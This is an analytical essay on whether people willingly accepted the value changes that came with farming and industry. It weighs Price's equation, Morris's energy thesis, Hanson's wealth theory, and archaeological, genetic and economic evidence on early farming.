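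One test of Grace's view is whether people drop a value fairly soon after it stops being useful, as they should if it is only a means. Disapproval of premarital sex, for example, faded within a few decades of reliable contraception. But the attitudes to women that Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn traced to the plough have lasted long after the plough stopped mattering to most of the people who hold them. Hanson's reply to Grace about the ancients and happiness would settle the matter if it were true, but there are no surveys from ancient times to check it against.

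### How much of premise 1 survives

The premise that values differed is strongest for sex and gender in the industrial era, where surveys and behaviour both show a change within a few generations. It is nearly as strong for political values in the move from farming to industry. Most people now reject slavery and hereditary rule in principle, while the people who left records during most of the farming era did not.

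The earlier change, from foraging to farming, is less certain in every domain. Mobile foragers like the !Kung and the subjects of a pharaoh lived under very different political rules, and probably held different beliefs about those rules. But some foragers had slaves, many early farmers had no kings, and historians have to guess at what most peasants thought. Religion probably changed a lot, though long after farming began, and the change may have been smaller than scholars once believed.

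Violent behaviour changed a lot, but it is hard to measure how much values about violence changed. Work and wealth provide the least evidence that values changed. Farmers seem to have worked longer than foragers, but that doesn't show that they cared about different things, and people in industrial societies tolerate both bosses and extreme wealth.

None of these findings shows a change in the deeper wants that Grace and Ranalli have in mind, such as happiness and security.

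## What made values change?

Premise 2 of the precedent argument is that economic competition drove the past changes in values. This matters for premise 3, that people accepted the changes, because a group can lose a competition by dying out, without ever accepting the new values.

In a hypothetical valley, most people forage and distrust chiefs, while a few farm and revere them. A thousand years later, nearly everyone there reveres chiefs. At least five processes could have produced this result.

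- Replacement: the farmers had more children than the foragers, or killed them, or drove them away. The average attitude changed, but nobody changed their mind.
- Imitation: the foragers saw that the farming villages were larger and stronger, and copied them, chiefs included.
- Response to new incentives: fields and fences ruined the hunting, so a family could eat only by working for someone who owned land, and it paid to respect him.
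- Wealth-conditional values, which are attitudes that people tend to hold when rich and safe and to drop when poor and threatened: farming left people hungrier and more frightened, and frightened people are readier to follow a strong leader.
- Persuasion: a priest convinced the foragers that the gods had chosen the chief.

The last four are all kinds of conversion, in which individuals change their values or children come to hold different values from their parents. Competition between groups can drive replacement and imitation, and may have changed the incentives, but it has much less to do with wealth or persuasion. So whether people accepted a change doesn't settle whether Premise 2 is true of it.

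### Replacement and conversion in numbers

In 1970 George Price, an American working in London, published an equation that separates replacement from conversion. To use it, give each person a score for some value, such as acceptance of hierarchy. Then count each person's successors, meaning the people in the later population who descend from them. Anyone still alive is their own successor, and a child counts as half a successor to each parent. The change in the average score is the sum of two parts:

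Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) / w̄ + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ) / w̄

Here zᵢ is a person's score, wᵢ is the number of successors that person leaves, and Δzᵢ is the difference between the successors' average score and the person's own. A bar over a letter marks an average, and E is the average over everyone in the original population. Cov is covariance, which is positive when people with high scores tend to leave more successors. In *Price's equation made clear*, Andy Gardner defines selection as the covariance part and transmission as the other part. When the scores measure people's values, selection amounts to replacement and transmission to conversion.

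Suppose the valley has 80 foragers, who score 0.2 on acceptance of hierarchy, and 20 farmers, who score 0.9. The average score is 0.34. Over some generations, foragers leave an average of half a successor each and farmers leave eight, so there are now 40 foragers and 160 farmers. If all the children share their parents' values, the average score rises to 0.76. The covariance between score and number of successors is 0.84. Dividing it by two, the average number of successors per person, gives 0.42, which is the entire rise.

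Suppose instead that everyone leaves exactly one successor, but sixty of the eighty foragers come to think like farmers. The average is again 0.76. The covariance is zero because nobody has more successors than anyone else. Sixty people have each moved by 0.7, so the average change across the population of a hundred is also 0.42.

The two processes can also combine. In the last row of this table, the farmers double, the foragers hold steady in number, and 56 foragers convert.

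| Case | People scoring 0.2 | People scoring 0.9 | Average | Due to selection | Due to transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 | 0.34 | | |
| Replacement only | 40 | 160 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Conversion only | 20 | 80 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Both | 24 | 96 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

A visitor who arrived afterwards would find four people in five accepting hierarchy in each case. But where only replacement happened, no forager took up the farmers' values, so there is nobody who could have accepted them. To support premise 3, a defender of the precedent argument has to show that a good part of the change was conversion and that the converts were willing.

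Replacement can't be the whole explanation, however, because the first farmers descended from foragers. Some people's values must have changed, unless a few foragers had always favored having chiefs. The change may have been too gradual for any generation to notice.

A large selection term also doesn't prove that anyone competed. If the number of farmers had grown eightfold on land that the foragers never used, and the number of foragers had stayed at eighty, the average would still have risen to 0.67. Gardner stresses that the equation is true by definition and is not a prediction. It describes how a change came about, but doesn't explain why some people left more successors or why others changed their minds.

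The equation has another limit when the trait is cultural. A child gets all its genes from two parents but can pick up opinions from anyone. Nettle (2020) argues in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that culture is a system of inheritance only as a metaphor or an idealisation. He suggests that customs may often look well designed for their purpose more because of bias in what people pass on or pick up than because of selection. Farmers' values could therefore have fitted farming closely because people kept adjusting them, without badly adapted groups having to die out.

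### Morris on energy

Morris's slogan is "each age gets the thought it needs", by which he means that the way people capture energy determines how they organise their society, and so what they value.

In his 80,000 Hours interview, he explained that a society like Louis XIV's France couldn't work in the Kalahari desert. Foragers have to keep moving and can't store much, so bands that treated everyone alike did better than bands that didn't, and in time their members came to believe that equality was right. Other arrangements worked better in farming societies. A man with large fields needed labourers, but harvests were too small for him to attract them with wages, so he forced them to work. Over time, clever people in such societies came to justify this. Aristotle, for example, thought that some people fulfilled their nature only by taking orders.

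Morris explains the position of farm women in a similar way. The average number of births per woman rose from a little over four among foragers to nearly seven among intensive farmers. Grain needs a lot of threshing and grinding, and a permanent house needs much more cleaning than a temporary camp. Somebody had to do this work while the women were pregnant or nursing, and nearly every farming society that historians can document settled on keeping women at home and sending men out. Morris admits that we can observe only the outcome, not what people were thinking. This seriously limits what we can learn about whether the women agreed to this arrangement.

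Industry once again changed which values brought economic success. Countries that let women take jobs had many more workers, and countries that let Jews own property gained from their investments. But nobody knew in advance which system would work best. The Nazis and the Soviets chose command from the top, and Morris treats their defeat by the democracies as the outcome of a vast experiment.

Morris is more cautious in the interview than in the book. He says energy sets the advantages and disadvantages of people's choices but doesn't determine what kind of society they have. He also points out that Athens and Sparta both lived off farming but differed greatly in their politics and their treatment of women.

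His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that competition must be weaker now, since Australia would become poorer if it banned women from working, but probably nobody would invade it. Morris disagreed, saying that competition has never been mainly about violence. A seventeenth-century nobleman who failed to draw his sword when a stranger insulted him would lose everyone's respect, while a Stanford professor who stabbed a rude student would lose his career. Both have to judge which response will serve them better. Wiblin then offered a softer version, in which people see how their old values are holding them back and eventually give them up, and Morris accepted it.

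This exchange makes Morris's thesis easier to believe but also much weaker. By the end, "competition" covers any situation in which one way of behaving brings more benefit than another. The professor who keeps his temper is responding to incentives, which doesn't require a rival group to displace his own. If that counts as competition, premise 2 is very likely true, but we can no longer tell from it whether the losers changed their minds or disappeared.

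One of Morris's own stories, retold in Pitetti's (2017) review of the book, *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, has the same ambiguity. Morris and a companion went on a research trip to Kenya determined not to behave like colonial anthropologists with a staff of underpaid locals. They soon found that they couldn't look after themselves, and hired local women to fetch their water and cook. Morris takes this as a case of values adjusting to a farming society. Pitetti objects that Kenya belongs to the same fossil-fuel economy as England, and that Morris had also relied on poorly paid foreign labour at home, where he didn't see it. A simpler reading is that Morris's behaviour changed but his values didn't, since he could have hired the women and still thought the arrangement unfair.

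### Does each way of living reward one set of values?

Bisin's main complaint is that Morris assumes that competition selected the values that suited each economy. Bisin grants that villages with ranks and religious beliefs were well suited to farming. But showing that values suit an economy doesn't show that competition produced them, and he finds no evidence in the book for the selection Morris describes.

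He distinguishes two kinds of selection in the theory. Institutions spread because groups that have them do better than other groups. Values spread because individuals decide what is right, in what Morris calls "billions of little cultural competitions". Neither process has to lead to a single result.

Which values help a group outcompete its neighbours depends on whether groups win by having more children, fighting better or producing more. Bisin cites a model by the economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica in which societies expand by conquest and the winner is the one with the most left over after feeding itself. This favours rules that hold the population down, such as requiring couples to own property before they marry and punishing births outside marriage. In Morris's account, by contrast, farmers spread because they had so many babies. Strict rules about sex could fit either account,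 since Morris's farmers also wanted to be sure who their heirs were, which illustrates how easy it is to find some advantage in a custom once we know it survived.

Competition between individuals does not settle a society's values either. Once most of a village punishes people who defy the chief, it makes sense for everyone else to obey him. But if most of the village punished people who gave orders, equality would be just as stable, so the same economy could support either norm. In models that Bisin built with the economist Thierry Verdier, parents deliberately raise their children to share their own values, and a society's eventual values depend on where it started. This would help explain why today's industrial countries range so widely between traditional and secular values.

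Bisin also warns against assuming that selection leads to good results. Anthropologists have long asked why so many people took up farming if it made them worse off. Part of Morris's answer is that farmers destroyed the habitat of the wild plants and animals that foragers ate. Each new farm made foraging worse for everybody else, so more families turned to farming. Competition could therefore have spread farming even if it left all of them poorer than if none had farmed.

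### Did Morris take competition for granted?

The classicist Richard Seaford, one of the book's four commentators, makes a more political objection. He thinks Morris simply assumes that competition and efficiency drive all cultural change. Seaford argues that these are the assumptions of modern capitalism, and that Morris makes them look like facts of nature by projecting them onto all of history. Pitetti reports that Seaford finds Morris's conclusions closer to "the ideas of our ruling class" than to the thought our age needs.

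Morris replies that critics who look for ideology behind everything are like Dorothy looking for the wizard behind the curtain in Oz, and that this wizard is "a figment of modern academics' imaginations". He argues that people can come to hold the values that suit their age without being deceived, because they have common sense, which he defines as the ability to learn from experience.

Seaford is right that the assumption of competition needs evidence, but its source doesn't show that it is false. Farmers did spread at the expense of foragers across much of the world, and capitalism had nothing to do with it. Morris's reply has a different weakness, because he later equates common sense with embracing markets and wage labour, as Pitetti notes, and this is close to what Seaford accused him of. And if people can learn from experience which values serve them, incentives could explain why values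 changed without any selection between societies.

The reply also leaves out people who learned from experience that the prevailing values served somebody else. Bisin highlights Seaford's point that a theory of values as adaptations can't explain their role in overturning one class's power over another. The Chinese rebels who called themselves Levelling Kings lived off the same fields as their masters but drew very different lessons from that life. Morris could answer that most such rebels lost, but then hierarchy may have lasted because soldiers enforced it rather than because people's common sense led them to accept it.

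### Hanson's account of the industrial era

Hanson agrees with Morris about foraging and farming. In his review, *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, he argues that both eras lasted long enough for selection to work. Foraging lasted many thousands of generations and farming a few hundred, and war or famine ended one culture after another.

Hanson thinks this explanation fails for industry. Fewer than a dozen generations have lived in industrial societies, and most people in them now have enough to eat whatever they believe. In his view, the wars of the period, though terrible, were too small and too rare to select strongly among cultures. Citing the World Values Survey, he says little of the change came from successful nations displacing others, or from successful people having more children than their neighbours. He says that mostly the same people changed their values as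 they got richer. Other researchers attribute much of the change to younger generations, which would also count as conversion.

Falling birth rates are another problem for Morris. If industrial values are adaptations, it is odd that the people who hold them have so few children. Morris answers that it is too early to know the long-run effects, and that the childless rich may still win if they become brain emulations and make many copies of themselves. Hanson doesn't rule this out, but he can't see how it would explain low fertility today, since nobody's values could have adapted to a technology that doesn't exist.

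Hanson proposes that human values have always depended on wealth. Ten thousand years was enough time for cultures to adapt to farming but not for genes to adapt fully, so forager attitudes still come more naturally to us. Farming societies suppressed those attitudes with fear, religion and pressure to conform. As people became rich and safe, these pressures eased, and people returned to something like forager values. Hanson has been developing this idea since 2010.

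He makes an exception for work, where he sees modern people as hyper-farmers. His review suggests that this is because selection has been strong among firms even while it was weak among nations. Firms start up and fail all the time, and the survivors copy one another's methods. An office worker can help vote out the government and sleep with whomever she likes, but if her firm lets everyone ignore the schedule, a stricter competitor may put it out of business.

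Hanson's theory fits the timing of many changes better than Morris's does, but wealth can't be the only cause. Qatar is one of the world's richest countries per person, yet it has kept its monarchy and its laws against sex outside marriage. The nobles of the farming era were also rich, and many were as relaxed about sex and as averse to toil as Hanson would predict, but they showed no sign of returning to forager equality. Perhaps they needed safety as well as wealth, or perhaps equality appeals less to people who would lose by it.

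If Hanson is right, the industrial era is a poor precedent for accepting alien values, because people were returning to attitudes that came naturally to them. It isn't surprising that they're content with the change. The poverty and competition that Hanson expects among ems would reverse the industrial changes, so our satisfaction with becoming richer and freer gives us little reason to expect to like that reversal.

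### A test with language models

In 2026 Hanson tried to test his theory, as he describes in Overcoming Bias' *Staying Like Foragers*. He asked three large language models to list a hundred cultural changes in the West for each of four periods, and then to score each change as a move towards forager ways, towards farmer ways, or neither. He left out the changes the models could not classify and averaged the results.

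From 1926 to 2026, 89 per cent of the classifiable changes went towards forager ways. For the two centuries before that, the figures were 59 and 65 per cent. From 1400 to 1726, the figure was only 37 per cent, so most went towards farmer ways. Hanson concludes that his theory explains much about the last century and less about earlier ones.

The figure for 1400 to 1726 is the most interesting, because a model that assumed history moves steadily towards freedom probably wouldn't have produced it. But the exercise is weak evidence. The same models chose the changes and scored them, and a model prompted with a question about foragers and farmers may pick changes that are easy to sort. The models were probably also trained on Hanson's posts, and on Morris and Boehm, so their answers may partly repeat the theory. The list has only a hundred changes, and fewer once the unclassifiable ones are removed,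 so 59 per cent isn't far from an even split. Every change also counts equally, so a minor one, such as a new style of dancing, could offset a major one, such as the end of serfdom.

A better study would have historians who didn't know about the theory draw up the lists, and other people score them without knowing the period. Even a strong result would show only which way values moved. Morris also thinks industrial people are closer to foragers on political equality, and he explains it by competition. Telling the two theories apart would require cases where their predictions differ, such as a country that became rich without facing rivals, or one that faced strong rivals and stayed poor.

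Hanson thinks wealth explains only part of how values changed over the last century. He says travel, trade and talk also made people feel part of much larger communities, so educated elites came to treat the whole world as their band. Schools brought large numbers of young people together, and the youth cultures that formed there have changed core values quickly. These are cases of persuasion and imitation, though the young mostly imitated one another rather than a more successful group.

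### Did values lead or follow?

The theories so far all treat values as the result of something else, but Bisin argues that values could just as easily be the cause. He cites the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, who credits the industrial revolution largely to a change in what people admired. She says the English and the Dutch had come to respect merchants and inventors before factories appeared. Bisin himself thinks values and institutions developed together. In his account, respect for hard work and saving helped to open up English institutions, which then rewarded people who worked and saved.

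A change in religion may also have come before farming and helped to cause it. More than eleven thousand years ago, people who lived on wild food put up huge carved pillars at Göbekli Tepe, in south-eastern Turkey. Klaus Schmidt, the archaeologist who led the excavation, suspected that the need to feed the crowds who gathered there helped push people into farming. But nobody knows what the builders believed, and feeding the crowds is only one of several possible reasons why people in the region began to plant crops.

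A church can also change people's values. In a 2019 study in *Science*, Jonathan Schulz and colleagues found that people are more individualistic and less conformist in places that spent longer under the medieval Western Church. They propose that the Church's ban on cousin marriage led to this difference by breaking up large clans. Other explanations remain possible, but the ban had no obvious connection with how Europeans got their food.

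Morris gives ideas a larger role than his slogan suggests. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked whether fossil fuels might have changed values by giving people the leisure to think about morality and the money to act on their conclusions. Morris said this could well be right and called it the same theory as his own. He explained that both versions treat energy as the ultimate cause and differ only over the immediate cause, which nobody has yet established. Later he said that one of the shifts that enabled industrial democracies to work was Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill arguing for letting people make up their own minds.

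The precedent argument, however, depends on the immediate cause of the change. People who gave up their old values after careful thought have accepted the new ones in a way that people who lost a war, or had no surviving children, have not. A theory that fits all three causes equally well can't support premise 3. The abolition of slavery is the hardest case to classify, because campaigners argued for it for decades while the economy was also changing.

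Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thinks that over very long periods values changed mostly because technology did. In an online discussion, he doubted that farming arose because people had become less egalitarian, keener on slavery or more attached to living in one place. He thinks such changes resulted largely from new technology and the economy that grew up around it. He guesses that if technology and the economy had not changed, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed from that of 10,000 BC by less than half as much as it did, though he admits that he is measuring the difference intuitively.

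Another participant pointed out that vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in China for centuries, even though southern China has a similar climate and crops. Garfinkel agreed that such differences can last a long time, and added that Europe has been mainly Christian and the Middle East mainly Muslim for over a thousand years. His claim is that over longer periods, the available technology affects which kinds of society appear and survive. He said random drift might matter more if selection weakened in future. Hanson thinks this has already happened, and he uses "cultural drift" to mean changes in a culture's values that no longer track what helps the culture survive.

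Garfinkel's order of events seems more plausible for farming than for industry, where McCloskey's evidence gives some reason to doubt it. But it makes the word "accepted" harder to apply. A family that planted wheat in a bad year was deciding about food. If landlords and kings came many generations later, the family had not agreed to them, however willingly it planted. By the time anyone could see what farming had led to, there were usually too many people to live on wild food again.

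## Did people take up farming values willingly?

People take up a way of life willingly only if they have a tolerable alternative and nobody forces them. These conditions are hard to check for the first farmers, because writing appeared in south-west Asia about six thousand years after farming. The evidence has to come from DNA, bones, seeds and ruins, and from people in recent centuries who had the chance to farm and turned it down.

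### Who became farmers?

In Denmark, most of the first farmers were immigrants. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) compares DNA from 100 skeletons spanning about 7,300 years with chemical traces of diet in the bones and pollen from a Danish lake. For some 4,500 years the foragers were a single continuous population. Then, about 5,900 years ago, people arrived whose ancestry went back largely to the early farmers of Anatolia, in modern Turkey. The earlier skeletons belonged mostly to people who lived on seafood, and the later ones to people who ate crops and livestock. The newcomers also began to clear the forest.

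These farmers had between 10 and 35 per cent forager ancestry, but most of it came from foragers their ancestors had met before reaching Denmark. Only some of the farmers had ancestry from Danish foragers, and it made up less than about 10 per cent of their total. Most of those who did lived at least five hundred years after the first farmers arrived.

At least one local man took up the farmers' way of life. Dragsholm Man, who died around the time the farmers arrived, had a forager's ancestry, but he ate like a farmer and was buried with farmers' goods. Archaeology is unlikely to find a clearer convert, yet he could have joined the farmers because he admired them, because he was hungry, or because they had captured him as a boy.

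About a thousand years later, people with ancestry from the eastern steppe replaced most of the farmers too. The local farmers contributed only 3 to 18 per cent of the later population's ancestry.

Other regions had different histories. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow*, a study of 56 ancient people from central and eastern Europe, found that the population of the lower Dnipro valley in Ukraine continued for 4,000 years, up to the end of the Neolithic. But archaeologists define the Neolithic in this region mainly by pottery, rather than by the start of farming as they do elsewhere. Many people there still lived by fishing and hunting, so the valley is a poor example of foragers becoming farmers.

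Central Anatolia is a better example. *Late Pleistocene Human Genome Suggests a Local Origin for the First Farmers of Central Anatolia* (Michal Feldman and colleagues, 2019) compared early farmers there with a forager who had lived in the region some 15,000 years ago. The farmers drew about 80 to 90 per cent of their ancestry from the local foragers, so most of the change must have come from foragers taking up farming. But relatives of these Anatolians later carried farming into Europe, where they mostly replaced the people they found, so the first farmers' willingness tells us little about how most of Europe came to farm.

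DNA can't show whether the converts were willing. A forager woman who married a farmer by choice and one whom raiders carried off would leave the same genetic trace in their grandchildren. A low share of local ancestry doesn't prove there was a massacre, either. Allentoft and colleagues say they don't know how the Danish foragers disappeared, and some may have lived on for a while in small groups or become farmers. But unless the converts had very few children, there can't have been many. Premise 3 of the precedent argument, that people accepted the change, can therefore be true of only a small part of Denmark's forager population.

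### What did farming offer?

The economist Samuel Bowles doubts that farming made people richer. If it had, it would be easy to believe that they chose it. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive* (2011), he estimated how many kilocalories people got for an hour's work from crops and from wild foods. He counted time spent grinding and husking, and allowed for seed and storage losses. Nobody can measure the work of people who lived eleven thousand years ago, so he used data on more recent foragers and on recent farmers with hand tools, most of whom had plenty of land.

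Wild foods yielded an average of 1,662 kilocalories an hour and cereals only 1,041, or 63 per cent as much. Farmers also depend on fewer species and wait longer for their food. When Bowles allowed for these drawbacks, the yield from cereals fell to just under 60 per cent of that from wild foods.

Most of the biases he lists would make early farming look better than it was. For example, farmers' grain harvest per unit of seed has risen at least fourfold in the last seven centuries. His data also omit the foragers who lived beside the richest rivers and coasts. His forager average, however, comes from only five populations, which differ widely. The figures are good evidence against a large early advantage for farming, but the exact ratio deserves little weight.

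Skeletons suggest that farming was also bad for people's health. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted. Relative to this prediction, Neolithic people were nearly 4 centimetres shorter than the foragers before them. When the researchers also allowed for wider differences in ancestry, the gap shrank to less than 3 centimetres, which could be due to chance. If the gap is real, the likely causes are poor food and illness in childhood. Bowles pointed out in New Scientist (2011) that crowding people together with their animals could have made them ill even if food was plentiful. The first farmers could not have foreseen any effect on their grandchildren's height.

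Bowles does think that a little farming could have made sense for a forager family. A garden only had to produce more for the time spent than the least productive part of their foraging, such as gathering tiny seeds. Barley on the best ground near the camp might easily do that. But as the garden grew, the family would have to give up better wild foods to work worse land. This explains why many foragers grew a few crops, but not why some gave up foraging almost entirely.

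Bowles explains the spread of farming by competition between groups. A few groups in unusual places may have found it worthwhile to farm full time. They could raise more children because they stayed in one place, and they had reason to arm themselves because other people could steal their grain and animals. These farmers could then push their neighbours aside, even if the farmers worked harder and ate worse. If he is right, farming did not have to appeal to most of the people it affected in order to spread widely.

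### Farming and private property

Bowles later worked with another economist, Jung-Kyoo Choi, on how the first of these groups could have started. Bowles and Choi (2013), in *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene*, argued that farming and ownership developed together, since neither made much sense without the other. They revised this in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property* (2019), arguing that some private property usually came first.

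Many foragers share any large amount of food that one of them brings home. Under this rule, a man who clears a plot, saves seed and weeds for months must share the crop with neighbours who did none of the work. Two men of the Batek, a foraging people in Malaysia, once planted some rice. The rest of the group harvested it, and the two men felt obliged to share it with everyone and gave up farming.

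A lone farmer can't solve the problem by declaring that the crop is his. In the model, people meet in pairs, each with some food. Those whom Bowles and Choi call Civics divide food equally, but fight anyone who has refused to share in the past. Those they call Bourgeois keep what they produced and defend it. They usually leave other people's food alone, but they contest it with probability μ, because it isn't always clear whose it is. If the food is worth v and losing a fight costs c, owning pays better than sharing only when the share of owners in the group is above

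b* = [v(1 − μ) + c(1 + μ)] / 2c

Suppose the food is worth 10 and the harm from losing a fight is 20. If owners contest one another's food half the time, b* is 0.875. In a group of forty, a person would then gain by becoming an owner only if more than 35 people were owners already, so a group of sharers will normally go on sharing. If owners contest food only a tenth of the time, the threshold falls to 31 owners.

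Bowles and Choi think that something like this fall happened when the climate grew warmer and steadier about 11,700 years ago. More foragers could settle beside rich supplies of wild food. Houses and full grain stores have more obvious owners than herds of gazelle do, so there was less to fight about. Even then, a group would cross the threshold only if an unusual number of people happened to stop sharing at about the same time. This would be very rare, but so was the independent invention of farming, which happened perhaps a dozen times at most, though foragers everywhere knew that seeds grow into plants.

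Ownership can then make farming worthwhile even where it produces less food. Suppose a forager brings home 10, while a farmer harvests 12 but has used 3 as seed, for a net 9. If everyone shares, the forager keeps 5 and the farmer keeps 6, or 3 after subtracting the seed. If everyone is instead an owner, and people contest wild food half the time but crops only a tenth of the time, the forager is left with 2.5 and the farmer with 7.4 after average losses from fighting. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on crops being much easier to defend than wild food. That assumption is reasonable, since a single hectare of early wheat could supply more than two-thirds of a family's calories for a year, while foragers ranged over about 60 square kilometres for every five people.

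Several archaeological cases fit the model. At Huaca Prieta, on the coast of Peru, people fished with nets and floats, which individuals or families probably owned, before they grew beans and avocados in earnest. In parts of California, people owned boats, stores and bead money but never took up farming, which the model also allows if crops offer too little. The model can't confirm that people at these sites thought about ownership as Bowles and Choi suppose, because ownership leaves few traces of its own.

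Nobody in the model is forced to farm, which seems to support premise 3, but the choice is less free for people who convert late. Once most of a group have become owners, anyone who still insists on sharing will have to fight for food and will do badly. The last people to convert might have preferred the old rules and converted only because they had nobody left to share with.

Bowles and Choi also admit that chance is unlikely to explain the change in a village of a hundred families, since too many people would have had to adopt the new rules at once. They suggest that people in such villages may have met and agreed on the rules as equals. Early villages such as Mureybet, in Syria, had large buildings that archaeologists think were for meetings and rituals. If villagers did debate ownership there and agree to it, that would be closer to prior consent than anything else in the history of early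 farming. But no one knows what they discussed, and they could hardly have foreseen kings and tax collectors.

### Did rulers impose farming?

The archaeologists who excavated Abu Hureyra, another early farming village in Syria, thought that foragers with good wild food all year were unlikely "to have started cultivating their caloric staples willingly". The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson suggest that an elite forced mobile foragers to settle, and that farming followed.

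The dates make this hard to believe. Bowles and Choi compared the dates of each region's first domesticated crops and first state, meaning a central government with ultimate control over justice and the use of force. Their dates for five of the regions are below, in years before the present.

| Region | First domesticated crops | First state |
|---|---|---|
| South-west Asia | 11,500 | 5,500 |
| Northern Peru | 10,000 | 2,200 |
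| Mexico | 9,000 | 2,400 |
| China | 8,000 | 4,100 |
| Highland New Guinea | more than 7,000 | none until colonial rule |

Even without a state, a chief can bully people, but the first farmers had weapons and could leave. Graves and houses at Abu Hureyra show no sign of rulers, or of growing inequality as farming began. The pillars at Göbekli Tepe are the usual evidence for an early elite, but the archaeologist Ofer Bar-Yosef, whom Bowles and Choi cite, thought farming in the region was at least five hundred years older than the pillars. Others believe the builders lived on wild food.

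Rulers played a much larger part in what came later. In *Against the Grain* (2017), James C. Scott, the political scientist who warned against taking peasants' deference at face value, argues that early states depended on keeping people where they could be taxed and put to work. Grain was easy to tax because it ripens above ground at a predictable time, and officials can measure, carry off and store it. Scott thinks many subjects fled when taxes, disease or forced labour became too much, and that states fought wars partly to replace them with captives. He also suspects that some city walls served to keep people in as well as enemies out.

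Laws from the period support part of Scott's account. In the eighteenth century BC, the Babylonian king Hammurabi prescribed death for anyone who sheltered a runaway slave, which suggests that slaves were trying to escape. But records of early Mesopotamia are patchy, and Scott acknowledges that historians disagree about how many of its people were slaves or captives. Some people also moved to cities by choice, for trade, work or safety. Scott's evidence shows that force was common, but not that most subjects of early states would have left if they could.

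Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali (2022) tested a related idea in *The Origin of the State*. They argue that hierarchy depended on how easily someone could take the crop. Farmers have to harvest cereals all at once and store them for months, so a tax collector knows when to come. They can leave cassava and many other roots in the ground until they need them, and many of these roots rot quickly once dug up. Economists had often assumed instead that fertile land led to hierarchy by giving farmers a surplus that could support a ruling class.

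The three economists compared societies around the world using ethnographic records and estimates of how well different crops grow in each place. Hierarchy was deeper where cereals had a large advantage over roots and tubers. Once they took account of this, they found little sign that productive land by itself led to hierarchy. Highland New Guinea fits the pattern, since people there grew yams, bananas and taro for thousands of years without forming a state.

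If they are right, farmers came to live under rulers because they grew a crop that others could seize, not because farming had taught them to admire rank. They may still have consented in part, since bandits could seize grain too and farmers may have been glad of a lord who kept bandits away. But farmers who gave grain to a lord for protection from other armed men had little choice.

States also spread farming to people who had avoided it. Bowles and Choi cite Scott's earlier research on governments that tried to make mobile peoples settle down and grow cereals, because settled farmers were easier to tax. Rulers probably didn't invent farming, but they did force it on some later peoples.

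### Small steps

The best case for willing adoption is that people took up farming so slowly that there was little to resist at first. Around 14,000 years ago, foragers at Jeftelik in western Syria gathered wild cereals. *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)* concludes that these were one part of a broad and flexible diet, and that people only sometimes cut them with sickles. Thousands of years later, people in the region were planting cereals that still looked wild. According to *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation*, many scholars now think that people in different parts of the Fertile Crescent took up farming slowly and in their own ways, though others dispute this.

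*The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering* describes the change to farming as a series of small steps that each gave people a little more control over their food. Someone might weed around a patch of wild wheat one year and scatter some seed there the next. Nobody had to force her, and she could still gather acorns if the wheat failed.

For a long time, people could also go back to foraging, and some groups did. *Spread of the cycles*, a paper on feedbacks in human history, treats early farming as worthwhile once foragers were crowded enough, but not necessarily after conditions changed. As long as people could return to foraging, those who kept farming had a tolerable alternative, so it is fair to call their choice willing.

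The first people to plant seed had not agreed to what farming later became, and in time it was no longer possible to go back to foraging. By the middle of the twentieth century, only 21 per cent of the 870 small-scale societies in the data that Bowles and Choi use had mixed economies, getting between 35 and 65 per cent of their food from farming. More than twice as many relied almost wholly on either farming or wild food.

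Stored grain could carry people through a bad season, and this security probably attracted some of them to farming. But farming wasn't clearly more secure than foraging. A forager with dozens of foods can usually find something else to eat when one fails, while bad weather can ruin a whole village's crops at once. Bowles estimates that unpredictable supplies lowered the value of farmers' food by 8 per cent and foragers' food by 2 per cent. *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution* associates settled farming with crop losses, shortages and famine.

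Larger families may also have attracted people to farming. Mothers who don't have to carry small children from camp to camp can have babies closer together, and many people want more children. Farmers did have more children, but that doesn't show that they farmed in order to have them, or that the women wanted as many as they had.

There is a stronger case that people willingly took up settled life itself. In several regions people built permanent houses before they farmed, often where wild food was plentiful. Bowles and Choi note that populations were stable or falling when farming began in the Levant, and that some of the first farming villages were in areas rich in resources. If so, the people in them were not desperate, and chose to stay in one place when they could have lived much as their parents had.

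### People who refused

Foragers who lived near farmers sometimes chose not to copy them. At Boncuklu, in central Anatolia, foragers began to grow a few crops in the ninth millennium BC but kept hunting and gathering for centuries. Douglas Baird and colleagues found in *Agricultural Origins on the Anatolian Plateau* (2018) that people at nearby Pınarbaşı did not farm at all in the same period, though they had contact with Boncuklu. Foragers in Denmark did not take up farming until about a thousand years after farmers reached central Europe. They had some of the farmers' axes, so they knew there were other ways to live.

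Australia is the largest case. When Captain Cook sailed past Cape York in 1770, he was puzzled that its people grew nothing when nearby islands were full of useful plants. Much of the country was suitable for growing yams or cereals. Its people borrowed other tools and techniques from farmers to the north, and gathered wild versions of plants those farmers grew. Some writers argue that Aboriginal Australians did more planting than Europeans noticed, but few scholars think they relied on crops as their neighbours did.

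These refusals show that farming wasn't obviously better, but they are weaker evidence that foragers disliked farmers' values. The !Kung man who asked why he should plant when there were so many mongongo nuts was talking about food, and the two Batek men wanted to farm. Bowles and Choi think that Australians didn't farm because they lacked private property in the right things, in which case their own rules helped keep them from trying it. The evidence is also skewed by selection, because foragers who gladly became farmers stopped being foragers, so twentieth-century anthropologists met mainly the descendants of those who hadn't.

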